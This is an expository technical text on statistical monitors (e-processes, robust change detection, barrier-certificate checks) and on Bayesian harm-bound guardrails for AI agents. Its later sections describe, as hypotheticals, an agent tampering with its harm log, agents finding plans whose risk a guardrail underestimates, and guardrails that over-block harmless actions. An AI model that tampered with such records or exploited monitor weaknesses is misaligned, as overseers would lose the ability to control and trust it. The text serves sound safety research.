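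On four tabular datasets, Amoukou and colleagues' method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison isn't quite even, because they judged each method against its own version with true labels, so the two methods had different lists of harmful shifts. On US census data from other states and years, their method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful there, so some of the missed shifts may have been small.

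### Lower-end and upper-end alarms

All these tests raise an alarm when the lower end of an interval exceeds the tolerated level. Their guarantees limit false alarms but not missed alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy them all.

Suppose the classifier misread 3 of 100 checked signs. A 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.006 to 0.085, which includes the tolerated rate of 0.05. A rule that compares the lower end of the interval with the tolerated rate raises no alarm because the classifier may be fine, while a rule that compares the upper end raises one because it may not be. The two rules differ only in what they do by default when the interval contains the threshold.

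An upper-end rule can be sequential too. The engineer bets that the failure rate is below 0.05, and the alarm stays on until the money reaches 20. If each correct reading multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95 and each misreading divides it by 5, the alarm turns off after 73 correct readings in a row, compared with 59 for the classical test with a fixed sample size. If the failure rate is 0.05 or more, the probability that the alarm ever turns off is at most 5%.

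The upper-end rule isn't automatically better when missed alarms are very harmful. Suppose the true rate is either 0.01 or 0.10, and someone checks every sign.

| True failure rate | Rule that starts with the wrong action | Average signs until it switches | Extra loss per sign | Total extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Upper-end | 120 | 0.80 | 96 |
| 0.10 | Lower-end | 160 | 1.00 | 160 |

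With these costs, the upper-end rule has the lower expected loss only if the probability of the higher rate is above about 0.38. Labelling fewer signs multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it doesn't change this figure. The lower-end rule is therefore reasonable for a classifier that has just passed thorough tests in similar conditions, but the upper-end rule may be better for one that has just moved to a new country.

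### When a larger set delays the alarm

In a sequential test, enlarging the credal set can lead to fewer alarms. In the earlier sections, it could only raise the upper probability of failure, so the upper-probability rule raised more alarms. *Regularized e-processes* (Martin, 2025) gives the standard construction for testing a whole set of distributions. The engineer bets against each distribution separately and uses the smallest resulting wealth. An alarm requires strong evidence against every distribution in the set, and adding another can lower the smallest wealth but never raise it.

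The density-ratio set shows both effects. The classifier misread 1% of signs in training, and no kind of image is more than *r* times as common in deployment as in training, so the failure rate is at most 0.01*r*. If this set describes what the engineer thinks may be happening, the upper-probability rule raises an alarm when *r* exceeds 5. If it describes which shifts the engineer is willing to tolerate, the test measures evidence that the actual shift is larger.

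Ramdas and Wang derive the best e-value for this set, the one whose logarithm grows fastest on average. For *r* = 5 and a true failure rate of 0.10, their formula gives the bet described above, in which a misreading doubles the money. For the engineer who chose *r* = 8 to be careful, a misreading multiplies the money by only 1.25, and the average time to an alarm rises from about 160 signs to about 1,200.

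(Taking the smallest wealth is not the only valid method. Ramdas and Wang note that when the engineer uses the best e-value for each set, enlarging the set can sometimes increase the apparent evidence against it.)

An engineer must therefore decide what a set describes before choosing its size. A set used for an upper-end alarm should reflect uncertainty about the present conditions. The tested set should contain only conditions in which the car should continue to drive normally.

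### Robust change detection

Risk-tracking tests limit the chance of any false alarm during the whole deployment. Change detection, which began in industrial quality control, instead accepts occasional false alarms and tries to detect a change as soon as possible. Its standard method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. For each observation *x*, it updates a score *S* by

new *S* = max(*S*, 0) + log[*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)],

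where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the distributions before and after the change. It raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold. Because the score restarts from zero whenever it becomes negative, a long clean record can't hide a recent change.

The engineer rarely knows *p*₁ and may not know *p*₀ exactly. In *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009) use a set of possible distributions for each. They look for a least favourable pair, which is roughly the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. Peter Huber had used such pairs for tests with a fixed sample size. Under certain conditions on the sets, the CUSUM test built for the least favourable pair has the shortest worst-case delay of all tests that keep false alarms rare enough for every distribution in the set for *p*₀.

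For the road signs, suppose any failure rate up to 0.02 is normal and any rate of 0.05 or more is harmful, so the least favourable pair is 0.02 and 0.05. With a threshold of log(1000), the average time between false alarms is at least 1,000 checked signs. The delay is approximately the threshold divided by the score's average gain per sign.

| Failure rate after the change | Test built for 0.05 | Test built for 0.08 |
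|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 420 signs | 740 signs |
| 0.08 | 155 signs | 130 signs |

The robust test needs 25 more signs to detect the larger change but 320 fewer to detect the smaller one. Here, allowing for more harmful distributions does protect against late alarms, because the test no longer relies on the change being large.

Detection can take even longer if the set includes very small changes. Unnikrishnan and colleagues simulated measurements with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whose mean then rose by an unknown amount between 0.1 and 3. These are the worst-case delays, rounded to whole observations, with one false alarm per 1,000 observations.

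| Rise in the mean | Test that knows the rise | Robust test | Test that estimates the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 243 | 496 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 56 | 57 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 22 | 12 |

The robust test was built for a rise of 0.1, so it took twice as long as necessary to detect a rise of 1. The test in the last column, which keeps re-estimating the size of the change, was faster for large changes but took twice as long for the smallest one. If the engineer cares only about rises above 0.6, a smaller set would give a faster robust test.

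Unnikrishnan and colleagues also tried contamination sets, in which a small share of observations can come from anywhere, both before and after the change. The least favourable pair then limits how much any single observation can add to or subtract from the score. This prevents one faulty reading from setting off an alarm, but it also discards some evidence from genuine extreme readings. With 5% contamination, the robust test had a delay of 15.1 observations, compared with 9.1 for a test that was given both distributions. With 0.5% contamination, the delays were 11.3 and 10.4.

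### Learning the change from a few examples

Sometimes the engineer has a few examples of the harmful condition, such as ten images taken through a scratched lens. Xie, Liang and Veeravalli (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, put a Wasserstein ball around such examples and assume that the distribution before the change is known. The least favourable distribution in the ball is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the normal distribution. It has the form

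*p*\*(*x*) ∝ *q*(*x*) exp(−*C*(*x*)),

where *q* is the normal density and *C* is smaller near the examples. The test therefore takes the normal distribution and shifts probability toward observations that resemble the known cases. It doesn't need labels in deployment, since *x* can be a sensor reading or a monitor's score. But it detects the condition the examples came from, whether or not the classifier is failing.

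The ball's radius has to be large enough to contain the true distribution after the change. But if the ball also contains the pre-change distribution, that distribution is the least favourable one, so every observation adds zero to the score and the monitor never raises an alarm. The guarantee on detection delay weakens at smaller radii too. For two Gaussian distributions with equal variance, Xie and colleagues' upper bound on the delay exceeds the best possible delay by a factor of *W*²/(*W* − 2*r*)², where *W* is the distance between the distributions and *r* is the radius. If *W* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, the factor is 2.8. As *r* approaches 0.25, the bound goes to infinity.

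At several of the radii tested in simulations with 25 examples, the robust test beat a CUSUM test that fitted a normal distribution to the same examples, even though the data were normal. A larger radius worked better when the examples came from a larger change than the one in the test data. These results favor using a set of distributions over a single estimated distribution with the same data, provided that the engineer picks a suitable radius.

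Xie and colleagues also used motion-sensor recordings from 86 people who changed from walking to jogging. With ten examples of jogging, their test had an average delay of 25.6 observations, compared with 81.3 for a test that estimated the density of the new distribution. They didn't report a CUSUM test with a fitted normal distribution on these recordings, so this experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the ball.

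### Checking a learned safety certificate

E-processes can also test the assumptions behind an upper bound. A barrier certificate is a function *B* of a system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. The probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most the current value of *B*. A drone that starts with *B* = 0.1 therefore has at most a 10% chance of a collision.

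Engineers now often train a neural network to serve as *B*, but the trained function may violate the third condition when the wind or the floor plan differs from the simulation. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests that condition during each run by betting against it. After every step, the wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × (change in *B*), where λ is a stake chosen before the step. If the condition holds, this factor is at most 1 on average, so an alarm set to sound when the wealth reaches 20 will be false in at most 5% of runs.

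Suppose *B* never changes by more than 0.02 in a step, the stake is 25, and *B* rises by 0.01 at every step. Each step multiplies the wealth by 1.25, and the alarm comes after 14 steps. By then *B* has risen from 0.1 to 0.24, well below the value of 1 that marks unsafe states. Cao and colleagues adapt the stake to the data and can also vary the alarm threshold over a run of known length. The 5% limit still holds if this makes early alarms harder, but it weakens if early alarms become easier. In a test on a robot that acts on images and written instructions, combining the monitor with a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. The calculations averaged 0.43 milliseconds per step.

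As Cao and colleagues stress, an alarm means that the certificate has lost its support, not that a collision is coming. A collision without an alarm also does not necessarily mean that the test made an error, because one run in ten can still end in a collision when the certificate is valid and *B* = 0.1 at the start.

An engineer can combine this test with an upper-end alarm that triggers when *B* exceeds the tolerated risk. That alarm protects against missed failures only while the certificate is valid, which the e-process tests. The same combination works for a credal set. If the set gives the road-sign classifier an upper failure rate of 0.04, the engineer can use a sample of labels to bet that the true rate is higher, and enlarge the set if the wealth reaches 20.

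## Upper bounds on harm as a guardrail for AI agents

The road-sign classifier's monitor only has to detect misreadings, but an AI agent can also send emails, move money or delete files. A guardrail for such an agent estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Blocking a harmless action is a false alarm, and allowing a harmful one is a missed alarm.

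### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that uses an upper bound on the probability of harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule the member who is right, but the highest harm estimate on the committee can't be below the correct one.

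In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail also needs their posterior probabilities. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. Suppose a software agent proposes to delete an old folder, and the guardrail has three theories with equal priors.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
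|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the folder | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| A weekly report reads it | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| It holds the only copy of some customer records | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.018 |

The products add up to 0.034, the average probability of harm. With the threshold at 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average allows the deletion, while one that uses the most pessimistic theory blocks it. If the posterior is right, allowing the deletion has an expected loss of 0.65, against 0.97 for blocking it (using the same losses as for the road signs). But blocking would have the lower expected loss if the customer-records theory had a posterior of 0.06 instead of 0.03, and few engineers could defend one of those numbers over the other.

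### Bounds for independent and dependent data

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product, here the customer-records theory, and uses its harm probability. With enough data, the true theory will have the highest posterior. Any theory with a larger product must then assign harm a higher probability, so the probability the guardrail uses is at least as high as the true one.

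Bengio and colleagues don't specify how much data is enough, and the bound can fail with too little data. If the posteriors were 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, the first theory would have the largest product. The guardrail would then use a harm probability of 0.01 even if the folder did contain the customer records.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The proof for dependent data uses Ville's inequality, as the betting tests did. The inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. With a prior of 1/3 and δ = 0.06, the true theory's posterior has at most a 6% chance of ever falling below 0.02.

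The guardrail therefore ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. The highest harm probability under any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true harm probability. With α = 0.02, all three theories about the folder stay in the set, and the bound is 0.60, which holds with about 94% probability.

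New evidence can lower the bound. Suppose the folder's access log shows a pattern that is 20 times as probable if nobody uses the folder as it is under either of the other theories. The posteriors become about 0.994, 0.004 and 0.002. Only the first theory stays in the set, so the guardrail allows the deletion.

### How this differs from an upper probability

The highest harm probability among the retained theories is also the upper probability of harm over all their weighted averages, by the extreme-point argument given earlier. But the set itself comes from a single prior. A theory drops out once its posterior is small enough, so the set can learn where some credal sets can't. (Conservative Bayesian inference instead searches for the worst prior.)

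Because of the cut, a small change in a theory's posterior near α can change the bound sharply. The bound is 0.60 as long as the customer-records theory is in the set, whether that theory's posterior is 0.03 or 0.90. If the posterior falls to 0.019, the theory leaves the set and the bound drops to 0.10.

Unlike an upper probability, the guardrail's bound comes with a stated confidence. But calculating that confidence requires the prior of the true theory, and the engineer doesn't know which theory is true. Giving every theory the same prior solves this problem, but with a million theories, 95% confidence then requires α to be below 0.00000005, so the guardrail has to include theories that the data have almost ruled out.

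### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten options, called arms. Each arm has ten known features, coded 0 or 1. An arm's average reward is the number of features on a hidden list that are coded 1 for that arm. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all theories have the same prior probability.

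If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit equals the typical average reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several harm thresholds. Two used the bounds for independent and dependent data, one used the posterior average, and one used the true theory, which the others did not have. With α close to 0, the dependent-data guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions but also little reward. The independent-data guardrail was about as cautious, although the game violates its assumptions. With α close to 1, the dependent-data guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α,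 it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward.

The evidence for the pessimistic rule is weak. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 0.001. The guarantee applies only at very small values of α, where the guardrail blocks the most. At larger values, the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, the bound was usually too low when α was large.

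Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when its threshold was 0.1, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Keeping the total risk at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.002 per action. *G-CARB* (2026), which proposes a harm budget for whole episodes, proves that a low rate of harm per action can still mean a high risk per episode. For example, an agent that causes harm once in every 20-action episode has a harm rate of only 5% per action.

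### Averaging harm over the theories

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose "Scientist AI", a system that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals. Among other uses, it could serve as a guardrail for agents. It would average the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so it would put the risk of deleting the folder at 0.034 and allow the deletion. They favor averaging because ordinary training can settle on one of several equally good explanations. If only one of two such explanations predicts harm, the average still includes half of the risk it predicts.

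The proposal is more pessimistic about ambiguous rules, because its guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation. Suppose the rule "don't delete customer data" has a 90% chance of covering only current records and a 10% chance of also covering archives. A deletion might violate the narrow reading with probability 0.01 and the broad one with probability 0.30. The weighted average is 0.039, but the probability of violating at least one reading is 0.30 or higher. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough about the choice of theories, and cite Augustin's textbook on imprecise probabilities.

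*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the guardrail more precisely for a system that answers questions. The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with withholding it, by at least a chosen threshold. Both log-odds are estimates from one predictor that approximates the posterior average, so any extra caution has to come from the threshold.

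This rule can give a different result from comparing expected losses. Suppose one answer raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.034 and another raises it from 0.300 to 0.333. Both increase the probability by 0.033, so they add the same expected loss. But the first multiplies the odds of harm by 35 and the second by only 1.16. A guardrail that withholds answers when the odds at least double would therefore block only the first. The definition also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that a system needs a separate analysis where inaction carries risk.

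They also distinguish the threshold for each answer from a limit on the risk of the whole deployment, because the risks of many individually acceptable answers can add up to a large total. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

The strongest case for using the maximum instead of the average is an agent that could tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether the log records it. While the log works, both fit the data equally well, so their relative weights don't change. If the first theory has a weight of 0.02 and assigns tampering a 0.9 probability of harm, while the second assigns it zero, the average is only 0.018. A guardrail that keeps both theories in its set uses 0.9 and blocks the tampering. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system could avoid a first instance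 of tampering this way. If tampering succeeded, the false log would count as evidence against the correct theory.

### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds assume that the true theory is among the candidates and has a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues show how inference can fail without this assumption, using the example of a fair coin and two candidate theories, one of which favors heads exactly as much as the other favors tails. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other, however many times the coin is tossed.

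With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But this doesn't restore the harm bound, because a theory can predict everyday observations well and be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an online forum, argues that the assumption makes the guarantee circular. To check the assumption, engineers would have to establish that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm could occur, which is the problem the guardrail is meant to solve. The objection is serious, but a guardrail can still make the right decision without the true theory. If deleting the folder would break the payroll system, the customer-records theory would still block the deletion, though for the wrong reason. However, if the set lacks the true theory, it may also lack one pessimistic enough to block a harmful action.

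In 2026, Bengio and colleagues defended the assumption by allowing theories of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code. Every known scientific model can be written this way. But their prior gives shorter theories more weight, and in the Scientist AI proposal each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior. If the true theory has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, 95% confidence requires an α below about 4 × 10⁻³².

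Evidence also accumulates exponentially, so that number is less daunting than it looks. If each observation halves a rival theory's odds against the true one, about 105 observations will exclude a rival that started out equally probable. But observations will never exclude a rival that differs from the true theory only in its predictions about unobserved harm. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the data are sufficient for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards.

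### Approximate posteriors

No computer can calculate an exact posterior over all these theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate it, so that most of the computation happens before deployment. They concede that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

The pessimistic rule depends more than averaging does on finding unlikely theories. Missing the customer-records theory would lower the average harm probability from 0.034 to 0.016, but the maximum from 0.60 to 0.10. A program that samples theories in proportion to their posteriors needs 99 samples for a 95% chance of finding that theory at least once, and about 60,000 for a theory with a posterior of 0.00005.

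Bengio and colleagues would give Scientist AI all existing human scientific theories as hypotheses, to reduce the risk of overlooking one. They would also put confidence intervals around its harm estimates and use a stricter threshold when those estimates are uncertain. The guardrail would then block an action with a harm estimate of 0.034 and a margin of 0.02, much as the upper-probability rule would. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also recommended using safety margins, and withholding answers when the approximation error is large. But their safety argument excludes harm from unintentional mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and such mistakes are a major source of missed alarms.

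An agent can also make the guardrail's errors more harmful. When it searches thousands of plans for the most rewarding one, it may find a plan whose risk the guardrail underestimates, whereas a camera image doesn't depend on the monitor's weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Guardrails that block too much

Over-caution is the first open problem they list. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and a guardrail that retains such a theory will keep blocking those actions.

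Even with better theories, a guardrail may still have to block many harmless actions. Suppose half of all episodes end in a harmful action, and the guardrail can't distinguish it from the harmless action that ends the others. To keep the probability of harm per episode at or below 5%, the guardrail can allow at most 10% of the harmful actions, so it must also block at least 90% of the harmless ones. *G-CARB* proves this trade-off in general, and the trade-off applies whether the guardrail uses an average, an upper bound or anything else.

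Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behavior to the agent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea, in which a Bayesian agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks toward zero over time. It also proves that, while acting on its own, the agent won't cause any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. But the proofs concern an idealized agent, and a practical version would need computable approximations, which the paper leaves to future work. It would also need a mentor who responds in time and stays attentive despite frequent requests.
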